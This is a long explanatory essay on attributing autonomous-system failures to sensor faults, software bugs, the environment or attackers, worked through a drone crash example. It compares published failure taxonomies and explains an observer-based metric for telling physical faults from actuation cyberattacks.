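# Finding the cause of an autonomous system's failure: sensor, software, environment or attacker

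## What has to be told apart, and why it is hard

Failure attribution means using evidence to assign a failure to one or more causes. Autonomous systems include robots, drones, driverless vehicles and AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. When one of these systems fails, the usual candidates are a broken sensor, a mistake in the software, something in the surroundings, or a deliberate attack. Investigators work mainly from the log, the system's record of its measurements, commands and internal events, but quite different causes can produce much the same log.

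Suppose a delivery drone crossing a city drifts off its planned route, hits a building and falls. Its log shows a position error that grew for some seconds before the impact. At least four explanations fit. The satellite-navigation receiver may have been failing, so that its positions wandered. The software that estimates the drone's position may have had a bug. Buildings may have reflected the satellite signals, which then took a longer path to the antenna and arrived late. *GNSS Anomaly Detection in Urban Canyons* (2026), a survey of satellite positioning in cities, counts reflected and blocked signals as the dominant challenges there (GNSS is the general name for GPS and similar systems). Or somebody may have been spoofing the receiver with false signals. In the typical case that *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) describes, a spoofer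 transmits counterfeit signals on the frequencies that GPS uses, and the receiver locks onto them and reports a false position.

No log records the drone's true position, so the "position error" in it is a residual, the difference between what a model of the system predicts and what the sensors measure. The model here takes the last estimated position, adds the motion that the gyroscopes and accelerometers have measured since, and predicts where the next satellite fix should fall. The residual grows whether the fix or the prediction drifts, and a bug in the estimation software could make the prediction drift.

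### Fault, error and failure

Failure, error and fault are near synonyms in ordinary speech, but *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes them. A failure is the point at which the system stops doing what it should, such as when a drone leaves its route. An error is a wrong value or state inside the system, such as a position estimate that is twelve metres out. A fault is the defect or disturbance that causes the error, such as a cracked component, a bug or a false signal. The paper defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". An error is in the machine's memory whether or not anyone looks for it, but identifying a fault requires someone to judge what caused the error.

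A fault may not cause an error immediately. A bug can have no effect for years until an unusual combination of inputs triggers it. An error also doesn't always lead to a failure, since the estimator might have rejected the bad fixes and continued with its other sensors.

The sequence also repeats at every level of the machine. When the receiver delivers a wrong position, it has failed, and that failure is a fault for the rest of the drone. The drone's operator can simply replace the receiver, but the receiver's manufacturer has to find out what broke inside it. So "the cause" depends partly on where an investigator draws the boundary of the system, and two competent people can give different correct answers.

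The meanings of "error" and "fault" vary between fields, which makes incident reports harder to compare. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human mistake and a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software. Errors therefore lead to faults, the reverse of the order used by Avižienis and colleagues. *SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bulusu, 2025) keeps their order but uses "fault" for any deviation in a sensor, actuator or software signal, so a drifting satellite position fix is itself a fault, whatever caused the drift.

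### Once round the control loop

Suppose a drone's satellite fix jumps five metres east of its true position. The receiver, which is the sensor here, passes the fix to the estimator, the software that blends all the sensor readings into one position, speed and orientation. The estimator shifts its position estimate part of the way east. The drone now appears to be east of its route, so the planner, which holds the route, sets a course back to the west. The controller turns that course into a tilt and the tilt into motor speeds, and the actuators (the motors and propellers) carry them out. The drone then physically moves west. The accelerometers and gyroscopes register the tilt and acceleration, the compass readings change with the airframe's orientation, and all these readings go back into the estimator.

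When the position estimate is wrong, a controller that is working correctly keeps the estimated position on the route, so the drone's true position moves off the route by roughly the amount of the error. An investigator who plots the estimated track may see a drone that stayed close to its route until it hit something.

According to *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the low-level controllers that keep a drone stable run at around 400 cycles a second, and the higher-level ones that follow a trajectory run at 100 to 250. Within a second of the bad fix, the stabilising loop has run about 400 times, and almost every signal in the log differs from what it would otherwise have been.

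Bulusu writes the loop in three lines:

    x(k+1) = f( x(k), u(k), w(k) )
    y(k)   = h( x(k), v(k) )
    u(k)   = π( x̂(k), r(k) )

Here x is the true state of the machine at step k, y the measurement, x̂ the estimate of x, r the route and u the command. The letter w stands for disturbances to the motion, such as a gust, and v for disturbances to the measurement, such as a reflection. A false fix enters through v. It alters y, then x̂, then u, and through u the true state at the next step, which affects all later measurements. A gust enters through w and alters x first, but y, x̂ and u follow almost immediately. Within a few steps, both disturbances have affected the same quantities, even though they entered at different points.

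Feedback can distort the evidence in other ways. Bulusu points out that a robust controller can mask the symptoms of a failing sensor long enough for the trouble to spread. A controller can also produce misleading symptoms. *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives the example of a stabiliser that receives false motion readings, overcompensates and shakes the machine it was meant to steady. If a drone crashed this way, the wreck would suggest a mechanical or control problem. A residual can also disappear when the estimator resets. According to the manual for PX4, a widely used drone autopilot, an estimator that has rejected a sensor's data for long enough may reset its state to match that sensor. If the sensor was wrong, the residual then drops towards zero just as the estimate becomes false.

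Looking for whatever went wrong first helps to find the cause of a failure, but less than one might hope. *Reconstruction-Based Diagnosis through Gödel-Regularized Virtual Observability* (2026) tried this on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that is a standard test for researchers. The earliest group of symptoms contained the true cause in about two thirds of cases and would have sent an investigator to the wrong place in the rest. A random group of the same size would have contained the cause much less often, though ties could still leave several possible causes in the earliest group.

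### Different causes, the same error

Reflections and spoofing are the hardest pair to tell apart in the drone example, because they are physically alike to a receiver. In *GNSS Signal Authentication via Power and Distortion Monitoring*, Wesson, Gross and colleagues (2017) model both as one extra copy of the satellite signal, with its own delay and its own strength relative to the genuine one. If the genuine signal has a clear path, its echo always arrives weaker, so the receiver can test for that. Among tall buildings, the direct signal can lose 50 decibels or more, a factor of a hundred thousand in power, and the echo can then be stronger. In those conditions, they write, it is "not possible to reliably distinguish multipath from low-power spoofing" (multipath is the technical name for reflections). With a clearer view of the sky, received power and signal distortion taken together separate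 the two with high probability. The same receiver might therefore be able to tell them apart over a park but not in the street where the drone came down.

A failing receiver and a software bug can be as hard to tell apart, for another reason. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most of the bugs left in large programs depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, so they seldom recur on demand. Passing hardware faults behave the same way, and Avižienis and colleagues group both as intermittent faults. A technician who tests a surviving receiver on the bench and finds nothing wrong has therefore ruled out very little.

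In the design of diagnosis systems, an ambiguity group is a set of possible causes that the available sensors cannot tell apart. *AI Space Cortex* (2025) gives an example from a robot arm. The arm's diagnosis software should be able to tell a fault in a joint's motor from a fault in the encoder that reports the joint's angle. It cannot tell a fault in the arm's geometry from one in the sensor at the arm's tip, and better analysis of the data will not separate the two if the set of sensors is fixed.

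PX4's manual lists several causes of a drifting position estimate, some of which have recognisable signs. Strong vibration usually disturbs the height estimate as well as the horizontal position, while a badly biased gyroscope normally does not affect the height. Poor satellite accuracy tends to come with a rise in the speed error that the receiver reports. But these signs separate satellite trouble from other trouble, which is not enough to tell apart the four explanations for the drone. The autopilot's check on satellite data guards against "malicious or erroneous" signals alike. When the check trips, it marks the data as faulty but does not identify who or what was responsible.

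### Causes that combine

More than one of the four explanations can be true of the same failure. Reflections might have pushed the drone's position fix ten metres off, and a bug might have kept the estimator from rejecting it. Avižienis and colleagues note that system failures often turn out, on later examination, to come from several faults present together.

Two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other during tests in Oregon in December 2024. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which drew on documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), faulty readings from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, made it appear that the drones had landed. The software then shut down the propellers, in one case at 217 feet. A software update had made the sensors more susceptible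 to rain, and the model lacked a backup sensor that its predecessor had. That account involves a sensor, software, the weather and a design decision. The official probable cause, as reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, was only an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that, according to the board's final report, there was no rain in the area that day, which rules out rain as a cause.

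Attacks combine with other causes almost by definition, because an outside disturbance usually does harm only if the system already has a weakness that lets it in. Avižienis and colleagues call this weakness a vulnerability and class it as a fault in its own right. If someone spoofed the delivery drone, the drone also had a receiver that could not authenticate its signals, or an estimator that followed them too readily. Whether to list that weakness as a second cause or as a background condition is a matter of judgement and can't be determined from logs.

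### What the log leaves out

According to PX4's *Logging*, the autopilot by default records only while the drone is armed, meaning ready to spin its motors. It stores a selection of signals, many at reduced rates, and deletes the oldest files when the memory card fills up. Most of the cards the developers tested pause several times a minute, and the log can lose data if the buffer overflows during a pause.

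A sample log in PX4's *Flight Log Analysis* shows how coarse a flight log can be. In 68 seconds the logger stored 17,070 combined readings from the motion sensors, about 250 a second, but only 678 local position estimates, about ten a second. A controller that runs 400 times a second goes through forty cycles between stored positions. This gap doesn't matter for slow drift, but it can matter a great deal when investigators need to know which signal moved first.

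Other gaps result from choices made before the flight. PX4 never logs one of its measures of satellite drift. Investigators can re-run the estimator on recorded data only if the operator had turned on a more detailed logging mode and the drone ran a single copy of the estimator. Running several copies on different sensors gives better protection against a bad sensor, so it makes a crash less likely but somewhat harder to explain. If a log stops in mid-air, PX4's guide gives two main possible causes, a loss of power or a crash of the operating system. On many boards, an operating system crash leaves a small separate file on the memory card, which is available if the card survives.

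### Origin and location

People commonly sort failures into sensor, software, environment and attacker, but these categories mix origin with location. Origin is the source of a disturbance, which may be wear, design, nature or an attacker. Location is the part in which the disturbance first appears. "Sensor" is a location and "attacker" is an origin, so both can apply to the same crash. Published classification schemes often separate origin from location, as Bulusu does in placing GPS spoofing under an adversarial origin and the sensor layer.

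| Explanation | Origin | Location | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing receiver | wear or a manufacturing defect | sensor | a new receiver |
| Bug in the estimator | design | software | corrected code on every drone of the type |
| Reflected signals | surroundings | sensor | other routes, or a second means of positioning |
| Spoofing | attacker | sensor | a security response and a receiver that is harder to fool |

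"It was the sensor" correctly locates the failure under three of the four explanations, but an operator who knew only that would not know what to do next. Replacing the receiver fixes a worn part but does nothing about reflections or spoofing. A software bug grounds the whole fleet until someone fixes it, while a worn part may affect only one aircraft. If reflections were the cause, the operator may have to keep its drones out of certain streets. Spoofing involves the police or a regulator, and other aircraft nearby may be at risk that same afternoon.

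A wrong attribution can also lead to a fix that makes the problem worse. PX4's manual suggests that an operator with a vibration problem may raise the noise settings for the motion sensors, but warns that this makes the estimator more vulnerable to glitches in satellite positioning. An operator who mistook the effects of reflected satellite signals for vibration, and raised those settings, would make another crash more likely.

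The cause of a failure can also affect who pays for the damage. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) summarises a new EU directive that covers products reaching the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a lack of safety in its product, even if it was not to blame. *Recital 31* of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced by Prighter, adds that a lack of security updates can trigger that liability. So if an attacker brought the drone down, its maker might still be liable, and the dispute might then be about whether an update could have stopped the attack.

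Several kinds of evidence help show how well these causes can be told apart. Signal physics and statistics limit which causes a given measurement can distinguish. Fault trees, which diagram the basic events that could produce a failure, and Bayesian networks, which attach probabilities to causes and observations, help investigators reason from incomplete data. Field records give some idea of how often each cause occurs, although they contain only what somebody decided to write down. Experiments can measure accuracy because researchers plant the fault and therefore know the right answer. Comparisons between investigators who analyse the same case measure only consistency, since investigators can agree on a wrong answer. Completed accident inquiries add cases in which money, reputations and sometimes lives depended on the answer, but nobody could check it against a known true cause.

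## How failure taxonomies divide causes

A failure taxonomy is a fixed set of categories for sorting failures. It lets investigators record the same facts about every case and count how often each kind of failure occurs. Researchers have published many taxonomies for robots and other computer-controlled machines, and six of them show the main ways of dividing causes. The delivery drone is a fair test for all six because its operator would need to distinguish between a failing receiver, a bug in the estimator, reflected signals and spoofing.

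### Schemes for repairing and using robots

Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy studied ground robots that rescue teams and soldiers send into dangerous places. Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, gathered 44 examples of failures from 13 earlier studies and classified them using a scheme that draws on dependable computing and research on human error. The scheme first separates physical failures from human ones. It then divides physical failures into five classes by the part that failed. Crestani, Godary-Dejean and Lapierre (2015), in *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Autonomous Mobile Robots*, list these classes as effector, sensor, power, communication and control system. (Effectors are the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings.) Human failures are either design failures, which people introduce while designing, building or modifying the robot, or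 interaction failures, which they introduce while operating it. Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004), in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, applied a version of this scheme to 15 robots over three years.

Physical failures also get two labels that matter to a rescue team whose robot has stalled. A failure is terminal if it ends the mission, and field-repairable if the crew can fix it with the tools they brought.

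Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, focused on untrained users whose robot has just done something odd. They found that Carlson and Murphy's scheme omitted memory lapses, deliberate violations such as directing a robot into a wall, and uncertainty arising from the environment and other agents. Their scheme divides failures into technical and interaction failures. Technical failures occur in hardware or software, and software failures are further divided into design, communication and processing failures. Interaction failures arise from the robot's interactions with its environment, other agents and people, so they include human error and deliberate violations.

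Honig and Oron-Gilad attach six attributes to every failure, whatever its source: how badly it affects the robot's functioning, how badly it affects people's willingness to accept the robot afterwards, how relevant it is to other robots, how often it happens, its context, and its symptoms. Separating symptoms from causes lets an investigator record that the position estimate drifted before deciding why. Later work has mostly added detail on social failures. According to *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (2023), Honig and colleagues have since merged the scheme with a taxonomy of social failures by Tian and Oviatt.

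### Schemes with a place for intent

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, each with two values. Five apply to nearly any fault: whether it arose in development or in use, whether it lies inside or outside the system, whether nature or people caused it, whether it affects hardware or software, and whether it is permanent or transient. The other three are whether the people responsible meant harm, acted deliberately, and were competent. The viewpoints give 2^8 = 256 combinations, but many are impossible because, for example, a fault caused by a cosmic ray can't be malicious. Avižienis and colleagues identify 31 likely ones. *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015) reproduces an earlier version by Laprie, which had five viewpoints and 17 classes.

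Separating harm from deliberateness is useful because some faults are deliberate but not malicious. Designers introduce such a fault when they knowingly leave out a protection to save money, as a drone maker would if it chose a receiver that cannot authenticate its signals. The competence viewpoint is harder to apply because competence cannot be determined from logs. Avižienis and colleagues expect that a board of inquiry or a court would have to decide it when the losses are serious.

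Malicious faults are either malicious logic or intrusion attempts. Malicious logic is harmful code that somebody places in the system during development or later. Intrusion attempts come from outside, and Avižienis and colleagues include those that use physical means such as radiation. Spoofing therefore fits the second group, even though a spoofer never enters the drone's computer.

*Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021) is about designing teams of robots that keep working under adverse conditions. It classifies stressors, meaning disturbances of any kind, in two ways. A stressor is targeted if there is intent behind it and untargeted otherwise. It is also either stochastic, if the robots' own model covers it, or out-of-distribution, if not.

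The second distinction is between stressors that designers can handle by tuning a model's parameters and those that require changing the model. Suppose the drone's estimator treats errors in the satellite fix as random, with a bell-shaped distribution. The shape is the model, which Prorok and colleagues write as g, and the mean and standard deviation are its parameters, θ. Nobody can predict the next error, but if it comes from that distribution, it is a stochastic stressor and the designers need only tune θ. An error that the distribution does not cover requires a change to g. By definition, designers cannot prepare for such a stressor before the flight, so the robots have to adapt while they operate, or somebody has to learn from the data afterwards, which is close to what an investigator does.

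The same disturbance can change class when the software changes, because the class depends on the drone's assumptions as much as on the cause of the crash. Some estimators use a heavy-tailed error model, which allows for occasional very large errors. A badly reflected signal could count as stochastic for a drone with such an estimator, but the same reflection would be out-of-distribution for a drone that assumes a plain bell curve.

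A "targeted" stressor is not necessarily hostile. Prorok and colleagues give the example of human drivers who share a road with autonomous vehicles and pursue their own goals, with no wish to disrupt anyone. They add that targeted stressors often depend on the system they affect and can adapt to changes in it. But a disturbance that varies with a drone's behaviour is weak evidence of intent, because reflections also depend on where the drone is and how it moves.

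Bulusu's *SoK* covers machines that combine computing with physical motion or processes, and classifies each disturbance on three axes. The origin is unintentional, adversarial or control-semantic, meaning that the software's model of the machine no longer matches the machine. The layer is the physical process, sensors, estimator, controller, firmware or network. The effect is a corrupted value, a disturbance in timing, or a mismatch with the model. The axes overlap, although Bulusu calls them orthogonal. If a drone takes on a heavier load and its control settings stay the same, the control-semantic origin and the model-mismatch effect describe nearly the same fact.

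### Cause, condition and effect

The newest of the six, *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* (Thierauf and Scheutz, 2026), analyses reports from about 450 deployments of Sentry, an autonomous deep-sea vehicle. Because no one can repair Sentry at the bottom of the sea, Thierauf and Scheutz wanted categories that a robot could use itself to work out what had gone wrong and plan around it.

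One taxonomy classifies each failure by cause, condition and effect. The cause is hardware, software, the environment or human error. The condition is the state of the robot or its surroundings linked to the failure, together with whether the failure is constant or intermittent and whether it came before, during or after that state. The effect is abortive if the mission cannot continue, deviative if the robot did something other than planned, and degradative if nothing noticeable has changed yet but trouble is building up, as when a badly tuned controller strains the motors.

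The drone's failure has the same effect under all four explanations. It strayed from its route, which is deviative, and then crashed, which is abortive. The condition could be more informative. If the position error appeared only while the drone was between tall buildings, reflections become more plausible, although a spoofer might also choose to stand there.

### The drone crash under six schemes

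The table gives the class that each explanation would receive. Where a scheme has no suitable class, it shows the nearest one.

| Scheme | Failing receiver | Bug in the estimator | Reflected signals | Spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avižienis and colleagues | natural, internal, hardware | human-made, internal, software, from development | natural, external | human-made, external, malicious |
| Carlson and colleagues | physical: sensor | human: design | no class; nearest is physical: sensor | no class; nearest is physical: sensor |
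| Honig and Oron-Gilad | technical: hardware | technical: software | interaction: environment | interaction: other agents, or deliberate violation |
| Prorok and colleagues | untargeted | untargeted | untargeted | targeted |
| Bulusu | unintentional, sensors, value | unintentional, estimator, value | unintentional, sensors, value | adversarial, sensors, value |
| Thierauf and Scheutz | hardware | software | environmental | no class; nearest is environmental |

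The row for Prorok and colleagues omits their second distinction, stochastic versus out-of-distribution, because any of the four causes could be either, depending on the estimator's model. A bug also fits their scheme poorly, since it is part of the robot and hardly something the robot encounters. They do mention data spoiled by incorrect processing, so "untargeted" seems the least bad choice. Ordinary bugs are similarly hard to place in Bulusu's scheme, where unintentional faults come from natural sources and control-semantic faults often arise without an explicit bug.

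Only the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues separates all four explanations cleanly, and even that depends on where the investigator draws the boundary of the system. If the company that wrote the flight software investigates and draws the boundary around its own code, the receiver falls outside it. A worn receiver and a reflected signal then both count as natural, external faults that reach the software through its input. They may still differ in persistence, since wear tends to be permanent and reflections come and go, but a loose contact in the receiver would also cause a fault that comes and goes.

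Honig and Oron-Gilad's scheme separates sensor, software, environment and attacker only in its subcategories. Recording only the main division, technical or interaction, puts reflections and spoofing in the same category. The subcategory for deliberate violations also comes from research on human error, and an outsider transmitting false signals fits it poorly.

Neither Carlson and Murphy's scheme nor Thierauf and Scheutz's has a class for attackers. Carlson and Murphy's would class spoofing as a sensor failure, along with a failing receiver and reflected signals, although the three need different remedies. In Thierauf and Scheutz's, the "human" class covers mistakes by an operator or planner, so the nearest class for spoofing is "environmental", partly because they describe hostile agents as being in the environment when they discuss other schemes. Spoofing would then be in the same class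 as reflections, and these two causes are already the hardest pair to tell apart by measurement. The omission matters little for Sentry, because an attack on the sea floor is improbable. But Thierauf and Scheutz present their framework as applying equally to other types of robot, and it does not apply equally to a drone over a city.

Several of these categories overlap because they mix a failure's origin with its location, as "sensor" does in Carlson and Murphy's scheme. "Hardware" and "environmental" overlap in Thierauf and Scheutz's scheme because the environment often acts by damaging hardware. Thierauf and Scheutz count devices that fail under deep-water pressure as hardware errors but contact with the seabed as an environmental one, although the sea affects the vehicle in both cases.

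Bulusu's axes avoid this mixing, but wear and surroundings share the value "unintentional", so a failing receiver and a reflected signal get identical codes. The layer can also mislead, because Bulusu defines it as the place where a disturbance first becomes visible or actionable, which depends on what the drone monitors. If no check catches a false position fix, the first visible sign may be a diverging estimate, and an investigator could reasonably enter "estimator" as the layer even though the receiver was spoofed.

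### One label for several causes

The crash may also have had a joint cause, with reflections corrupting the fix and a bug keeping the estimator from rejecting it. Avižienis and colleagues call this multiple faults and classify each fault separately. They also distinguish independent faults, which have different causes, from related faults, which share one. Related faults usually produce errors that the system's own checks cannot tell apart.

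Thierauf and Scheutz criticise earlier analyses for following a single chain of cause and effect when a failure is often tied to several states at once. Yet they used language models to sort the dive reports and told them to return only one of four words for the cause: hardware, software, environmental or human. Their scheme allows several conditions for one failure, so a second cause could still be recorded as a condition, but anyone who counted only causes would miss it.

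In one of Thierauf and Scheutz's examples, a single label would hide several contributing causes. For Sentry's 510th dive, the crew fixed a methane sensor to part of the recovery gear on the outside of the vehicle. At speeds above 0.6 metres a second, the sensor caused uneven drag and Sentry wandered off its survey lines. An investigator could call this a hardware failure because of the added part, a human failure because people chose where to put it, or an environmental failure because the drag came from the water. It could also be called a software failure, because the controller could not hold a straight line against the drag and Thierauf and Scheutz count poor controller tuning as a software failure.

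Bulusu's scheme can record a failure with more than one cause if the investigator enters more than one value. It lists Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings, under two layers, sensor and actuator, although actuator is not among the six layers the scheme defines. Under Honig and Oron-Gilad's definitions, an error can also result from one or more faults. But their categories form a tree, and people who fill in a form based on a tree will tend to pick one branch.

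### Repair and recovery without blame

After the dive with the methane sensor, Sentry's crew planned to keep later surveys at or below 0.6 metres a second. That dealt with the problem without their having to choose among the four labels first. The designers of the coarser schemes could defend them in the same way, since people who want to repair a robot or keep it going, such as a rescue crew replacing a dead sensor, don't need to settle who or what was to blame.

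Some schemes leave out causes altogether. Thierauf and Scheutz summarise one by Staley and Scheutz that classifies a disturbance by whether it is transient, whether it has any impact, and whether the robot can predict, detect, avoid or mitigate it. If an underwater robot temporarily loses contact with its ship and could neither foresee nor prevent this, it should wait and perhaps keep moving until contact returns, whatever caused the interruption.

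Recovery methods differ in how much diagnosis they need. Crestani and colleagues distinguish passive methods, which use a controller robust enough to stay stable without diagnosis, from active methods, which adapt the controller to the fault and so depend on knowing which fault is present. Passive methods cope with only a few kinds of fault.

The drone mostly needs to know where the fault is. If the satellite fixes are bad, it could ignore them, steer by its camera and land. This would work equally well against a worn receiver, reflections or a spoofer, but it might fail against a bug in the estimator, because the camera's data would pass through the same faulty code. So a scheme that puts the first three explanations under "sensor" may be good enough for the next half minute of flight, but not for choosing a remedy after the crash.

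The defence is also weaker once other people reuse the records. If a fleet operator sorted a thousand failures under Carlson and Murphy's scheme, or under Thierauf and Scheutz's, the operator would record zero attacks however many there had been, because neither scheme has a category for them. A later reader could mistake that zero for evidence that attacks are rare.

Blame can matter even when no inquiry is expected, as with household robots. *A Taxonomy of Domestic Robot Failure Outcomes* (Cameron, Castle-Green and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme by Tolmeijer and colleagues for restoring trust, which separates design, system, expectation and user failures. Suggested responses include an apology or a fix when the robot failed and training when the user failed. The paper also cites evidence that people trust a robot less if they hear that its failure was their fault, so wrongly blaming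 the user does some harm in itself.

Another possibility is to derive the categories from the failure records. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) describes a method in which a model that handles both images and text infers a reason for each failure from the robot's perception data, task and actions. The method then groups these reasons into a taxonomy. The researchers tested it on RoboFail, a set of 100 simulated videos and 30 real demonstrations of robots failing at kitchen tasks, for which experts had already defined eight kinds of failure. With this method, designers don't have to guess the categories in advance, but the taxonomy can include only distinctions that the logs support. If reflections and spoofing leave the same trace, they would probably end up in one group.

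### The sensor that stopped mid-dive

Thierauf and Scheutz include an entry for traceability, which the other five schemes lack. They use it to record whether a condition caused the failure or only accompanied it. In their example, a sensor consistently stops working partway through a deployment, when the vehicle is deep underwater. They consider it more reasonable to infer that somebody has wrongly set the sensor to switch off after a certain time than that depth caused the failure. They contrast this with a flooded sensor, where depth is the cause.

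Depth and elapsed time are easy to confuse as causes because the vehicle goes deeper as time passes, so even a hundred similar dives would not show which one switches the sensor off. Depth would call for a stronger housing, and time for a changed setting. The distinction matters even more if the robot plans its own missions, as Thierauf and Scheutz intend. A planner that mistook depth for the cause would avoid deep water, perhaps giving up its survey, and the sensor would still switch off on a long shallow dive.

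That long shallow dive would also settle the question, because it separates time from depth, but reports of past dives may not include one. Thierauf and Scheutz acknowledge that such conditions are hard to assess from written records alone, and that finding causes generally requires access to the running system. Their prompt nevertheless asked the language models to answer either "correlation" or "causation", with no option for cases that could not be decided from the report.

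Suppose a delivery drone's position error always begins in one particular street, which it reaches ten minutes into every flight. Satellite signals reflecting off the buildings could explain the error, and so could a receiver that overheats after ten minutes. Flying the route in the opposite direction, so that the drone reaches the street at a different time, would help distinguish between these causes. The test would not distinguish reflections from a spoofer who is always in that street.

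## When measurements can separate a fault from an attack

A wrecked drone cannot be flown again, so an investigator often has only the measurements from the original flight. These can sometimes separate a fault from an attack, but in some cases no number of measurements would be enough. Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020) interviewed 19 security researchers and plant engineers for *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, a paper on industrial control systems, such as those that run waterworks. Eighteen either had no way to tell faults from attacks or had never come across a method that was close to robust. The difference matters because a suspected attack can shut a plant down for hours, while for a suspected fault the plant usually sends a repair crew and keeps the process running.

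Ahmed and colleagues also compare two pressure recordings from an experimental water network. One shows a leak that was part of an attack, and the other shows a fault that resembles a leak. A statistical detector would treat the two alike.

### Estimating an unknown disturbance

A residual shows that prediction and measurement disagree, but a single number gives little information about the cause. An observer, which is a model that runs alongside the machine, can extract more from the same data. It receives the same commands as the machine and continually corrects its own state towards the measurements. These corrections are normally small and in no particular direction, but if something is pushing the machine, they stay in the same direction and provide an estimate of the push.

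Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, build their method on such an observer. Their machine follows a linear model:

    dx/dt = A x + B u + η
    y     = x

Here x is the state, u the command and y the measurement. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B describes how commands act on it, and η is the unknown disturbance. The observer copies the model and adds a correction:

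    dx̂/dt = A x̂ + B u + L (y − x̂) / ‖y − x̂‖

The correction points along the residual, y − x̂, but its strength depends only on the gain L and not on how large the residual is. Subtracting the second model from the first gives the observer's error, e = x − x̂:

    de/dt = A e + η − L e / ‖e‖

If A is stable and L is large enough for the largest possible disturbance, the correction drives e to zero in finite time. It then holds e there by rapidly switching direction. With e at zero, the other two terms must cancel, so the correction equals η on average. A filter that smooths out the switching therefore gives a running estimate of the disturbance, including its direction.

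### Roy and Dey's metric

An attacker who can alter the commands adds some amount α to u, which disturbs the machine by Bα. A fault of size f disturbs it by Ef, where E records which parts of the state the fault pushes on. Engineers can obtain E by going through the ways in which each component can fail. All the disturbances that an attack can produce form a set, R(B), and all those that a fault can produce form another, R(E). Roy and Dey measure how far the estimated disturbance lies from each:

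    M(η) = ‖(I − B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ) η‖ − ‖(I − E(EᵀE)⁻¹Eᵀ) η‖

The first term is the distance from η to the nearest disturbance an attack could cause, and the second is the distance to the nearest one a fault could cause. A positive score therefore means a fault, a negative score means an attack, and zero means the two are indistinguishable.

In Roy and Dey's example the state has two components, B = (3, 2) and E = (2, 5), so each set is a straight line through the origin of a plane. The distance from a point (p, q) to the line through (a, b) is |aq − bp| / √(a² + b²). For the disturbance (2, 5), the distance to the attack line is |3×5 − 2×2| / √13 = 11/3.61, or about 3.05. The distance to the fault line is zero, so the score is +3.05. For (3, 2), the distance to the attack line is zero and the distance to the fault line is 11/√29, or about 2.04, so the score is −2.04. The table adds two disturbances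 that Roy and Dey did not try.

| Disturbance | Distance to attack line | Distance to fault line | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5): fault of size 1 | 3.05 | 0 | +3.05 | fault |
| (3, 2): attack of size 1 | 0 | 2.04 | −2.04 | attack |
| (5, 7): both at once | 3.05 | 2.04 | +1.01 | fault |
| (1, 0): a push on the first component only | 0.55 | 0.93 | −0.37 | attack |

Roy and Dey tested the method in two simulations. In one, a fault grew slowly towards a size of 5. In the other, an attacker replaced the genuine command with a constant one, which moved both components of the state to 1. Once the observer had settled, the score had the right sign in both simulations. But it was zero or negative for the first 0.2 seconds of the fault simulation, so someone reading it then could have mistaken the fault for an attack.

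The score also grows with the size of the disturbance. A fault a hundredth as large would score only +0.03, and a little noise in the estimate could reverse the sign. An investigator would want a band around zero in which the answer is "unknown", but the criterion doesn't have one.

### Faults and attacks that share a channel

Now suppose the fault enters the machine exactly where the attacker does, so that E = B. The two distances are then equal for every disturbance, and the score is always zero. A longer log or a better sensor wouldn't change that. The timing of the disturbance doesn't help either, because an attacker who controls α can make it rise and fall just as a fault would.

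Wear, a common fault, can make a drone motor deliver less thrust than the controller commanded, and so can a forged command for less thrust. Both act on the drone through the same motor, so nobody could tell from the drone's motion alone which had happened.

Faults and attacks are harder to separate when the attacker has access to more actuators. If the attacker can push every component of the state independently, R(B) contains every possible disturbance, so the first distance is always zero and the score can never be positive. Real faults then score zero, and anything that fits neither description well scores as an attack.

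Roy and Dey call an attack fault-mimicking if the attacker chooses α = B†Ef, where B† is a generalised inverse of B. Its effect is as close as the attacker can get to that of the fault f, but matches it exactly only if Ef lies in R(B). In their example, Ef lies outside R(B) because the attacker has only one channel, and its effect is in a different direction from the fault's. For a fault of size 1, the formula gives α = 16/13, or about 1.23, and a disturbance of about (3.7, 2.5), while the real fault would give (2, 5). The attack scores −2.5, so the method would still detect it.

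*Security of Distributed Parameter Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) also acknowledges that an attack designed to imitate a fault may be impossible to identify. For other cases, it suggests running two detectors in parallel, one for faults and one designed to be insensitive to them. If only the second raises an alarm, the cause is an attack. But if faults and attacks share a channel, a detector insensitive to the faults will also miss the attacks.

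### Testing the assumptions

Roy and Dey assume that the sensors measure every component of the state and that no attacker is corrupting them at the same time. The second assumption excludes covert attacks, in which someone alters the commands and also falsifies the measurements that would reveal the change. It also excludes most of the delivery drone's problem, because a failing receiver, reflected signals and spoofing all corrupt a measurement. An observer that relies on the receiver would register a false fix as a physical push on the drone.

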